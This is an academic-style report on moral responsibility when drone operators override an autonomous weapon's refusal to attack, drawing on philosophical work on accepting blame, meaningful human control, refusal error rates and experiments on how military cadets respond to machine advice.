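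Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, reply that a person who activates a robot does have a kind of indirect fault. If nobody vouched for the robot, nobody would switch it on and the harm would never happen. The person also knows that an autonomous robot might do something terrible, even if they cannot know what, so it makes sense to talk about recklessness rather than an accident that nobody could have imagined.

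The signature both authorises the robot's use and states that the signer accepts responsibility, and the reply does not separate the two. Two generals might send identical weapons over identical areas, one signing a form with a paragraph accepting responsibility and the other a form without it. Both would have made the harm possible, and both would have known that something might go wrong. If one was reckless, so was the other. The authorisation matters to blame, but the additional paragraph does not seem to.

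The premise that declarations do not change fault has one exception, which is vouching for something that others will rely on. A doctor who certifies a pilot as fit to fly without examining the pilot does wrong by signing, and so does a general who vouches for a weapon without reading the test reports. The exception does not cover a careful general who had read the reports, and Sparrow's critics needed an answer for that case.

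Champagne and Tonkens come close to conceding that acceptance is redundant for the operator. They observe that nobody can vouch for the Pope, because the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. They think that when we can connect a particular person to a particular act by a robot, we can assign blame in the ordinary way and don't need a blank check. An operator who reads a warning about a school and fires has this kind of connection to the attack.

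### Taking responsibility as a kind of promise

Kiener still thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm by taking responsibility for it. He means that they take on a duty to explain the harm to those with a right to ask. Often they must also apologise, look after the victims and take precautions against a repetition. This is close to the sense of "accountability" used in this report.

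Kiener compares the power to take responsibility with the power to promise. If you promise to help a friend move house, you owe the friend something you did not owe before, and the friend can hold you to it or let you off. The philosopher David Owens explains the power to promise by our interest in having this kind of authority over what others owe us. Kiener thinks that people who have suffered a harm have a similar interest, which someone can satisfy by taking responsibility. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, so that they don't have to depend on anyone's kindness, and they want to be able to say when the debt is settled.

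Only people involved in developing or using the system have the power to take responsibility for what it does, because an apology from a stranger would mean little and might distract from the people who ought to apologise. Unlike the blank check, this power also works after the event. The general could visit the farm workers' village the week after the attack and take responsibility there, even without having signed anything beforehand.

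David Enoch draws a similar distinction between being responsible and taking responsibility in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). One of his examples is a teenager who commits a crime although his parents did nothing wrong in raising him. We would still think badly of a parent who only pointed out, correctly, that the crime was somebody else's. Enoch argues that people can make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for things like a child's action or the unforeseen consequences of their own actions, and that they may sometimes have a duty to do so.

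Champagne and Tonkens object that the example works only because we already know who the parent is, and autonomous robots have no parents. The objection is fair for a robot whose origins nobody can trace, but less convincing for an army's weapon, since the general who sent it out is at least as easy to identify as a teenager's parent.

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, explains why we might expect this of people who are hardly at fault. Two truck drivers are equally negligent in not having their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks the two drivers deserve equal blame, because blame depends only on fault and neither of them controlled where the child ran. But we would be appalled if the first driver thought that his negligence was no worse than thousands of other people's and went back to work untroubled. He ought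 to treat the death as part of his own life and want to do something for the family.

Wolf describes this as a virtue without a name, related to generosity. Someone who has it offers to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear whether they were at fault. We might be puzzled if a bystander made the same offer. As with other virtues, people can overdo it, and Wolf thinks the unlucky driver's friends should remind him how small his fault was.

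Wolf's account fits the general's case well. The general should go to the village, explain what the army knows, arrange compensation and ground the weapon. A colleague who signed the same statement, but whose weapon happened to hit only tanks, has no reason to make such a visit. The two generals deserve the same amount of blame, possibly none. Wolf's remarks about the driver's friends also suggest how others should treat the general. If an inquiry treats the visit as a confession, it punishes the general for behaving well and will discourage other generals from making such visits.

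Taking responsibility requires something different of the operator who fired at the school, because it involves admitting a deliberate wrong. It would be grotesque for this operator to present an apology as an act of generosity. The operator's declaration before the attack was not such an admission, since someone who says "I accept responsibility" and then does the thing anyway has not begun to repent of it.

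The dilemma may arise again for answerability. Kiener has since argued, in *AI and Responsibility*, that using AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that people are answerable without having to accept responsibility. That seems right about both of our cases. We expect a driver to explain a dent to the car's owner even if the driver never signed anything, and a general who sends out a weapon surely owes at least as much to the people it hits.

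Even so, a promise can be worth making when the duty already exists. If a friend once spent a weekend helping you move, you probably ought to help in return, but promising to come on Saturday at nine makes the duty definite. After the attack on the bus, the general, a minister and several companies may all owe the families an explanation, and each can wait for the others to give it. If someone has signed an acceptance of responsibility, the families know whom to ask first.

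### What the signature adds when the operator already knows

The signature did not make the operator blameworthy for the attack on the school, but it may still have been useful because it settles who must answer for the attack, as it did for the general. This is a small gain, since a log of who gave the command would settle the same thing. But by signing, the operator also agreed to answer, and so cannot reasonably complain about being summoned to an inquiry.

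The operator's signature is also evidence of what the operator knew. An operator who did not sign could claim that the warning never appeared, or that it appeared for half a second during an emergency. A time-stamped acknowledgement makes these claims harder to believe. It is evidence about blameworthiness rather than a source of it, and it can mislead, for instance if operators acknowledge warnings by habit. The general's signature is much weaker evidence, because it proves only that the general knew the weapon might go wrong, which everyone already knew.

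A third possible benefit is deterrence. Champagne and Tonkens expect an officer who will take the blame to work hard to make sure the robots behave as they should. They also suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, because if nobody would, there would be little point in building the weapons. Signing may give an operator second thoughts, and experiments on how responsible people feel are relevant to whether it does.

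Deterrence only works if people expect consequences, and the philosopher Chomanski, replying to Taddeo and Blanchard in 2023, doubts that armies would impose any. His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, and the defence secretary accepted the advice of two senior commanders not to punish anyone. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which criticised a system in which commanders decided whether a case went to trial and investigators relied largely on soldiers' own accounts. In such a system, signing to accept responsibility would do little to deter an operator unless someone outside the chain of command could act on the signature.

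Chomanski has the opposite worry about armies that do enforce the gambit. Officers who have to sign for autonomous weapons might leave them in storage when the weapons could have saved lives. He compares such armies with the American drug regulator, which gets blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s its reviewers were ready to recommend approval of a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

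Champagne and Tonkens answer that armies could use less autonomous machines instead. But an operator faced with a refusal has a similar incentive not to sign, because they must sign to fire but not to leave the refusal in place. If the refusal was false and the enemy uses the ammunition in the building to kill six soldiers, no signed form connects the operator with those deaths. This bias towards holding fire is welcome if most refusals are sound, but dangerous if many are false. An army could reduce it by also asking operators to record their reasons for leaving a refusal in place, at least when their own side is in danger.

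Finally, a signature might honour the victims. Sparrow himself wrote that we owe it to our enemies that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths". A person who signs for a killing at least treats it as something that someone must answer for. But this kind of respect requires some thought about the people who may die, and an operator signing for the fortieth time that day is unlikely to give them any. In the attack on the school, the operator knew that children would die, and signing beforehand did not show them any respect.

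### Consenting to blame and to punishment

If the general was not at fault, people who blame the general for what happened to the bus are mistaken, even if the general agrees to be blamed. Similarly, a good essay does not become a bad one because an examiner persuades the student to accept a failing grade.

A person can fairly agree to bear a burden. The general might agree to resign or give up a year's pay if the weapon kills civilians, and it would then be reasonable to enforce the agreement. This is a kind of liability, and Champagne and Tonkens have a good argument for it, which is that people who enjoy high office should accept burdens in return. But they also want the general to be open to punishment. A court that convicts someone of a war crime condemns them, so it would be condemning the general for something the general did not do.

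The criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, as with the English pollution offence that Duff criticises. Kiener thinks the blank check cannot rely on this. Such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, while killing people who are trying to surrender is about as serious as an offence can be. The law also tends to impose this kind of liability on those who profit from a dangerous activity, and a commander is not the main beneficiary of a war. The general's prior consent does not help much either, because the general cannot foresee, when taking up the post, which harms will follow.

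Kiener adds that the proposal requires the signer to have both a lot of choice and very little. If acceptance comes automatically with the post, the general has hardly more control than someone under ordinary liability without fault. If the general can decide each time, nobody may accept on some occasions. Champagne and Tonkens have a good answer to this second problem, because on their proposal the robot stays switched off until someone accepts responsibility. The same rule would work for an override, since a drone that has refused to fire does nothing until somebody signs.

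A subordinate may not accept responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens use the word "voluntold" for people whom others have volunteered, and an operator may easily be one of them. The superior who holds the second key may also want the attack and write the operator's annual report. In their earlier paper, Champagne and Tonkens say that someone who accepts under compulsion is not liable, and that whoever compelled them arguably is. They suggest that front-line soldiers could formally record that they are using a robot unwillingly. For an override, the operator would need a way to write "I advised against this attack and was ordered to make it", along with the name of the person who gave the order.

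Pressure to sign is different from pressure to fire. If a superior bullied the operator into typing their name, the acceptance counts for little, as a promise made under threat would. But the operator may still be to blame for the children's deaths, because they could see the yard when they fired.

The hardest question for the blank check is whether punishing a volunteer could satisfy the victims. Champagne and Tonkens classify ways of finding a human to blame by who takes the initiative and when.

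| Who takes the initiative? | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person who will take the blame | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people | Framing | Scapegoat |

They think only the blank check, an offer to take the blame made before the attack, is just. If a film star asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur, a decent society would refuse, and it should also refuse anyone who offers to take the blame for a robot's killings after the event. But if a volunteer who is not at fault does not deserve prison for offering the day after the attack, it is difficult to see how offering the day before would make them deserve it. The best explanation for the difference is that the earlier volunteer also authorised the weapon, but we have seen that a person can do that without accepting blame.

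Champagne and Tonkens reject a fifth option, which is to punish the robot as if it cared. They recall that in 1386 the people of Falaise in France dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. The hanging may have satisfied the crowd, but it was not justice, especially if the pig's owner went free. A blank check of responsibility carries a similar danger. Suppose the bus was destroyed because a supplier faked the results of a safety test. If a general had promised to take the blame, the inquiry could conveniently end there, and the families would hate the wrong person.

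Champagne and Tonkens admit that victims may not always be satisfied, but say that some fair retribution is better than none. They also say that only people who deserve punishment should receive it, and it is doubtful that the careful general does. Some families might want the general in prison anyway. Others might value an honest account, an apology and a promise that the weapon will not fly again. A blameless general can offer at least the account and the promise.

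### What a specific undertaking can add

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps, and accepting responsibility is best suited to the two that concern accountability. Even there its use is limited, because the general has a duty to explain the attack on the bus but can say only why the army thought the weapon was safe enough to use.

Accepting responsibility does not directly fill the gap in culpability, but it can create blame indirectly. This follows from Kiener's comparison of acceptance with promising, and it also bears on the gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm.

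Suppose that instead of accepting responsibility for everything the weapon might do, the general had promised to review the video of every strike within a day and to ground the weapon after any doubtful one. Suppose also that nobody else had this job. In the third month the weapon fires at an empty school bus and misses, and the general does not watch the video. In the fourth month it destroys the bus full of farm workers. The general is now to blame for failing to prevent those deaths, and might not have been without the promise. The dilemma does not rule this out, because the general is at fault for breaking the promise, not for making it.

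A general who accepts responsibility for everything a weapon might do takes on no particular task to neglect. An operator, however, could promise before an override to keep watching the building and to abort the attack if people appear. If the operator then looks away and children walk into the yard, the operator is to blame partly because of that promise.

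## What an operator must know and be free to do

An operator who promises to abort an attack if children appear can keep that promise only if the camera shows them, there is time to react and the weapon still obeys commands. The decision to override depends on the same conditions, so we have to ask when an operator has the knowledge, control and free choice that blame usually requires.

### Knowledge, control and choice at the console

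If a drone refuses to attack a school and the screen shows only "protected building", the operator has little basis for judging the refusal. They need to know which rule blocked the attack and what evidence led the governor to apply it. If the word "school" comes from a five-year-old map, and the operator has last week's photographs of soldiers unloading shells there, they have good grounds for thinking the refusal is mistaken. They would not have such grounds if it came from a camera that detected children a minute ago. *White paper* (2026), which discusses transferring civilian research to defence, argues that operators cannot meaningfully override a decision they cannot inspect.

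Few operators will understand how the software recognises children, and they probably don't need to. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out that philosophers have left open whether understanding a system means knowing how it typically behaves or knowing its inner logic. For deciding whether to override, knowing its typical behaviour seems more useful, especially how often the governor refuses lawful attacks.

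An operator who releases one attack on one building controls that attack even in Himmelreich's strict sense, but loses control if the weapon then chooses other targets or if an enemy jams the link before the operator can abort. *White paper* therefore recommends testing override commands under the radio conditions of real operations, and sets this as a goal for 2029–2030. It describes meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement that no validated interface yet meets.

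Control also requires enough time for operators to understand the information and decide. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) accepts this, although it criticises the usual emphasis on human control. It also calls it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them so that humans can keep up. An override to fire partly avoids this problem, since the weapon waits for a human only after it has refused to fire.

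The operator can nearly always leave the weapon's refusal to fire in place, which takes no skill or speed, so they can rarely claim that they had to fire. The claim is more plausible if soldiers are dying under fire from the building, or if a superior has ordered the override.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control" without saying exactly what this means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but does not have meaningful control.

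Their definition draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that produced the action respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would have stopped it in a good range of circumstances. Acting from a severe phobia fails this test. The process must also be the person's own, which means they must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for it. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as their method, so they cannot blame it for the result.

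Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a system of people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions.

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

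Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge can explain what it means for a method to track a fact. A commander's method for finding out whether there are children at a target tracks that fact if it would report children when there were some and would not report them when there were none. A method can give many correct answers without tracking the fact. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

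A governor that relies on an old map has the same defect. It would report a school whether or not the pupils had left, so its refusal is weak evidence that they are still there. An operator with recent photographs may track that fact better, and an override could then bring the weapon's behaviour closer to the reasons of the people who wrote the rule, who wanted to protect pupils.

The effect of an override on tracking is harder to describe when the refusal is sound. Before the override, the weapon responds to the reasons of lawmakers and of whoever wrote the constraints. Afterwards it responds to the operator's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between proximal and distal tracking, where the first can be impeccable while the second fails. A weapon may do exactly what the operator wants without responding to the reasons of anyone further away.

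Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They would still call this meaningful human control, because the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons and its behaviour traces back to someone who understood it. The commander is plainly culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a rival view, on which a system must track the reasons that people ought to act on. A system that responds only to whatever moves its user is not under meaningful control in the full sense. On that view, overriding a sound refusal removes the weapon from meaningful human control.

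The rival view may be closer to what governments want when they demand human control, since they hope it will prevent atrocities. But the original definition seems better for deciding blame. It would be strange if an operator who knowingly bombed a school could say that the attack was outside meaningful human control because their reasons were so bad.

### Tracing an override to a person

Tracing can lead back to an earlier choice, as it does when we blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example involving more people, the collision avoidance system that steers modern airliners away from each other in an emergency. Pilots normally defer to it but can override it, and there are policies for when they should, such as when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden theirs.

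A pilot who discovers in mid-air that the system prevents them from avoiding a collision may be responsible for not having checked it earlier or asked somebody else to check it. But every pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did their work badly, the responsibility may lie with that person. Designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

A drone operator has a similar duty to find out, before the shift begins, what the governor bases its refusals on, how often it is wrong and whether they can see its evidence. If the army won't tell them, blaming them for misjudging a refusal is much less fair. An army could also copy the airlines by writing down when an override is warranted, so that operators have a standard for the decisions they accept responsibility for.

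Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how tracing can fail even when nobody means harm. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility both exist, but in different people. This could easily happen with an override if the operator types their name and only an engineer in another country knows that the map of schools is five years out of date.

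The signature therefore meets at most half of the tracing condition, because signing can remind operators that others will hold them responsible but cannot teach them what the system can do. Kozlovski makes a similar point about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough to satisfy tracing. The driver would also need suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible to act on that responsibility.

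Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty to take responsibility. This seems to go too far. A commander who feels nothing about the weapon's victims should not escape blame for that reason. Their formal definition avoids the problem because it requires only that the person be in a position to understand that others may hold them responsible. But feelings still matter for prevention, since people who don't feel responsible have less reason to check.

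### How much a refusal tells the operator

Suppose a governor refuses 90 per cent of unlawful attacks and 5 per cent of lawful ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any such weapon. How often a refusal is right also depends on what share of the proposed attacks were unlawful. An operator who hears only the two rates might conclude that a refusal is right about 90 per cent of the time, which does not follow.

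Imagine two armies that each propose 1,000 attacks.

| | Careful army | Careless army |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks proposed | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Unlawful attacks refused | 18 | 180 |
| Lawful attacks proposed | 980 | 800 |
| Lawful attacks refused | 49 | 40 |
| All refusals | 67 | 220 |
| Share of refusals that are sound | 27% | 82% |

If *u* is the share of proposed attacks that are unlawful, the share of refusals that are sound is

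$$\frac{0.9u}{0.9u + 0.05(1-u)}$$

Correct and false refusals are equally common when about 5 per cent of proposals are unlawful. Below that rate, most refusals are false. So the better an army is at choosing targets, the more often its operators will find that the governor has refused a lawful proposal.

Operators in the careful army would still be wrong to ignore refusals. A refusal raises the chance that an attack is unlawful from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, and nobody should bomb a building when there is more than one chance in four that it is a working school. An operator who overrides every refusal without looking releases 18 unlawful attacks along with 49 lawful ones, which makes the governor useless. An operator who never overrides stops all 18 unlawful attacks but also blocks the 49 lawful ones.

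An operator who can inspect the evidence does much better. If their own judgement about a refused attack is right nine times out of ten, they release about 44 of the 49 lawful attacks and about two of the 18 unlawful ones. This assumes that the operator and the governor do not rely on the same outdated map.

A single average can also hide large differences between rules and sensors. Suppose that 45 of the careful army's 67 refusals come from the map of schools and only three of these are sound, while 22 come from live cameras and 15 of these are sound. A refusal based on the map is then right about 7 per cent of the time, and one based on a camera about 68 per cent. The record of the particular rule and sensor would help operators far more than a single figure for the governor. Somebody would have to compile such records by investigating refusals afterwards, including those that operators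 left in place. Otherwise the army will learn about some wrongful overrides, when the bodies are found, but hardly ever about false refusals.

### When refusals become routine

In the careful army, operators meet nearly three false refusals for each sound one. Hospital staff face a worse ratio. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites a finding that only 10 to 20 per cent of clinical alarms need any intervention. It warns less about staff deliberately dismissing alarms than about "conditioned inattention", in which people who have heard thousands of unimportant alarms learn to assume that the next one is unimportant too.

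Other reviews of hospital research have similar findings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93 per cent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

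The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that some simulator studies found drivers comply less with collision warnings that have frequent false alarms, but others found similar compliance whatever the false alarm rate. In the paper's own experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. Operators might likewise ignore refusals for reasons other than how often the refusals are wrong, such as trust in their own eyes.

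A refusal is also harder to ignore than an alarm. A nurse can ignore an alarm by doing nothing, but an operator has to act to override a refusal. In Arkin's design, the operator must also check off each violation and obtain a second key. These steps will slow operators down, but people can perform quite long sequences without thinking, as when someone locks the front door and then goes back to see whether it is locked. A colleague who supplies the second key twenty times a day may become equally careless.

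Suppose an operator in the careful army has overridden forty refusals, all of which turned out to be mistaken. The forty-first refusal is correct, but the operator clicks through it in a few seconds and destroys a school with children inside. The log records that the operator acknowledged the warning, but they may not have taken it in.

The habit does not completely excuse the operator. They knew they were releasing a weapon and that the governor is sometimes right. A long run of false refusals does not justify ignoring a picture that would take ten seconds to check. If they had noticed themselves clicking without reading, their blame may trace back to that moment, as a drunk driver's blame traces back to the decision to drink.

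But unlike the driver, who chose to drink, operators do not choose how often the governor refuses wrongly. If the army gave them five seconds for each refusal and no access to the picture, most of the blame belongs elsewhere. The army could also see the danger more easily than they could, since an operator who overrides everything for a month leaves an obvious pattern in the records. In the careless army, where 82 per cent of refusals are right, overriding a refusal in the same few seconds would be reckless unless the army had hidden the record from its operators. An inquiry would therefore need to know how often refusals were wrong and what the army had told its operators about this.

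### Experiments on advice from machines

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested how 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy responded when a machine disagreed with them. The cadets played drone operators. Each saw a grid that showed groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies, with a probability of 10 to 50 per cent depending on how close they were.

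Attacking would reduce the expected number of deaths in some trials but not in others. If 30 allies each had a 10 per cent chance of dying, an attack would kill three of them on average, which is better than losing five. If 20 allies each had a 40 per cent chance, it would kill eight. In one block of trials the cadets had only a marked danger zone, in another they also had a scale showing the risk, and in a third they had a recommendation on whether to attack.

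The cadets attacked in about 54 per cent of the difficult cases, and the level of help did not significantly affect how often they attacked. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94 per cent of all trials with the basic help, 93 per cent with the risk scale and 96 per cent with a recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant. The researchers concluded that the machine had influenced the cadets, but the effect was small, and the task may have been easy enough for cadets to calculate the losses themselves.

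The same team's main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared decisions made without AI help, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. Cadets again played drone operators, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced their decisions. If this carries over to real weapons, a governor that tends to refuse could make operators more cautious. The study did not test this directly, because its AI only gave input and did not block anything.

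Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets who had time to get to know their adviser. For three months, 41 of them worked on command exercises with a humanoid robot assistant and the other 21 with a human one. Afterwards they considered an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million.

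After the cadets had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty cadets, or 48 per cent, changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of them ended with their original answer.

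These are large shifts, but the experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so we don't know how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The decision was also hypothetical and involved millions of deaths, and people may hold firmer views about a school they can see on a screen. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a cadet's answer to a moral question is a stable basis for accepting responsibility.

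In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people identified targets as enemies or civilians under uncertainty while a robot commented on their choices. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random and gave them no information. An operator who deferred to false refusals in the same way would override too few of them.

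In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report much less influence. They put 81 trainee officers in Australia in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each participant watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants made the lawful choice. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. But participants had been warned that the labels could be inaccurate, and the scenes were simple enough to judge by eye. The researchers also caution against concluding that labels would have no effect in a real battle.

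In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Cadets were more likely to switch if they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is a sensible response, and an army could encourage it with honest figures about its governor.

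Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of these trials. The figure is probably misleading, though it would be worrying if accurate, since ignoring a sound refusal is a similar mistake. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which came to 516 for cadets. But 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and 44 per cent of all trials had AI advice, which makes about 519 easier trials with advice. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly all of these, so many of the "rejections" may be cases where a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

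Machine advice influences some people in some tasks, and more so when they cannot easily see the answer for themselves. Operators who override a refusal are often in that position, because they may know the school only through the drone's sensors.

### Whether operators feel responsible

The Belgian researchers also asked cadets how responsible they felt for their decisions, on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). In the 2023 experiment the average was 84 with the basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation. The last two averages were significantly lower than the first but did not differ significantly from each other. Cadets gave only one rating for each block of 45 trials.

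The team also indirectly measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. People tend to perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, and psychologists use the size of this error to measure agency. In the 2023 study, the level of machine help had no significant effect on this measure. In the 2025 study, the measure indicated greater agency in morally difficult cases, while the cadets' own ratings of responsibility fell with both the aggressive and the conservative AI. It is not clear which measure to trust. People's reports may partly reflect what they think they ought to feel, but the perceived length of an interval is very different from moral responsibility.

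*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on time pressure, tested 36 cadets and officers who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack, with or without AI advice. The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants gave their ratings after seeing how the attack had turned out, which may have affected the ratings. The experiment gives little support to the researchers' expectation that hurried participants would rely more on the AI, since the only effect they report on the rate of attacks came from the type of situation.

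Time pressure may do more harm in other tasks. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment in which people inspecting X-rays of luggage did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not a machine helped them. In another experiment they cite, people managing unmanned vehicles noticed fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. If an operator has only a few seconds to read a refusal, their blame should depend on whether that was enough time and on who set the limit.

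Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied a machine that takes options away, which is closer to a refusal. The final sample was 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, for instance because of bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility and that of others.

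People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they knew less and had less causal influence on the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Decisions were more accurate only when people had one action left, and so no real choice. They could always reject every action, but did so in under 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone.

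Participants were not trained operators, and a crashed parcel drone matters less than a dead child. The ratings also reflect participants' feelings, which may be wrong. Even so, Faas and colleagues plausibly warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices", options that exist only so that somebody can be held responsible. An example would be a form that an operator must sign before carrying out an attack others have already decided on.

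Unlike the participants who had only one available action, an operator who can override a weapon's refusal to fire has two options, and leaving the refusal in place is often a good one. We might therefore expect operators who override to feel more responsible than those who approve a machine's recommendation.

None of the experiments described here tests an explicit acceptance of responsibility, and none lets people override a refusal. Researchers could test both by giving trained operators a governor with known error rates, asking half of them to sign before each override and letting the others override with a click. The most useful result would be how many sound and false refusals each group overrode. If signing reduced both equally, it would only have made operators reluctant to fire, but if it mainly reduced overrides of sound refusals, it would have made them check whether a refusal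 was sound.

### When a superior demands the override

Many operators will not be deciding alone. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, Axel Cleeremans and collaborators scanned the brains of 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, who either chose freely whether to give a victim a mild electric shock or followed orders. Participants had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders, judging by how long the interval between action and effect seemed to them. This held both when they gave the shock themselves and when they played a commander.

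The researchers found no significant difference between cadets and civilians, but the groups were so small that they could easily have missed one. Cleeremans notes that the cadets were training to be officers, who learn to take responsibility, and that an earlier study found a weaker sense of agency in people of low rank. An operator may well be junior to the person demanding the override.

Feeling less agency does not make someone less to blame, but it could make the signature less of a deterrent. An operator may sign, feel that the decision is the superior's, and fire without checking.

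Coercion affects what the operator was free to do. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose a prisoner to be shot, or else all the prisoners will die. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's view that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice. An operator whose superior threatens to shoot them has a similar excuse, but the risk of a bad report or a reprimand is no excuse, at least for killing children. That risk is still a good reason for an army to protect operators who leave a refusal in place.

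An order can also change what the operator knows, because the superior may have seen reports that the operator cannot see. If the superior says that a patrol searched the school this morning and found only ammunition, the operator has new evidence that the refusal is mistaken, and may reasonably rely on it if there is no time to check. The operator could also ask the superior to enter the report in the log. If the superior only repeats the order, the operator knows no more about the school and has the same reason to leave the refusal in place.

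## The responsibility of commanders

A superior who demands an override shares responsibility for the attack, whatever the operator has signed. Another officer may have approved the drone for the mission a week earlier, and a third may have spent a month ignoring reports that operators were overriding refusals without reading them. These three may deserve different amounts of blame, and international criminal law applies different rules to them.

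### Four ways a commander can be involved

A commander who orders an override makes the decision that the operator carries out. If the commander knows there are children in the yard, giving the order is about as bad as pulling the trigger. If the commander has not seen the picture, their blame depends on whether they should have asked why the drone did not fire. They usually should have, because asking takes a few seconds.

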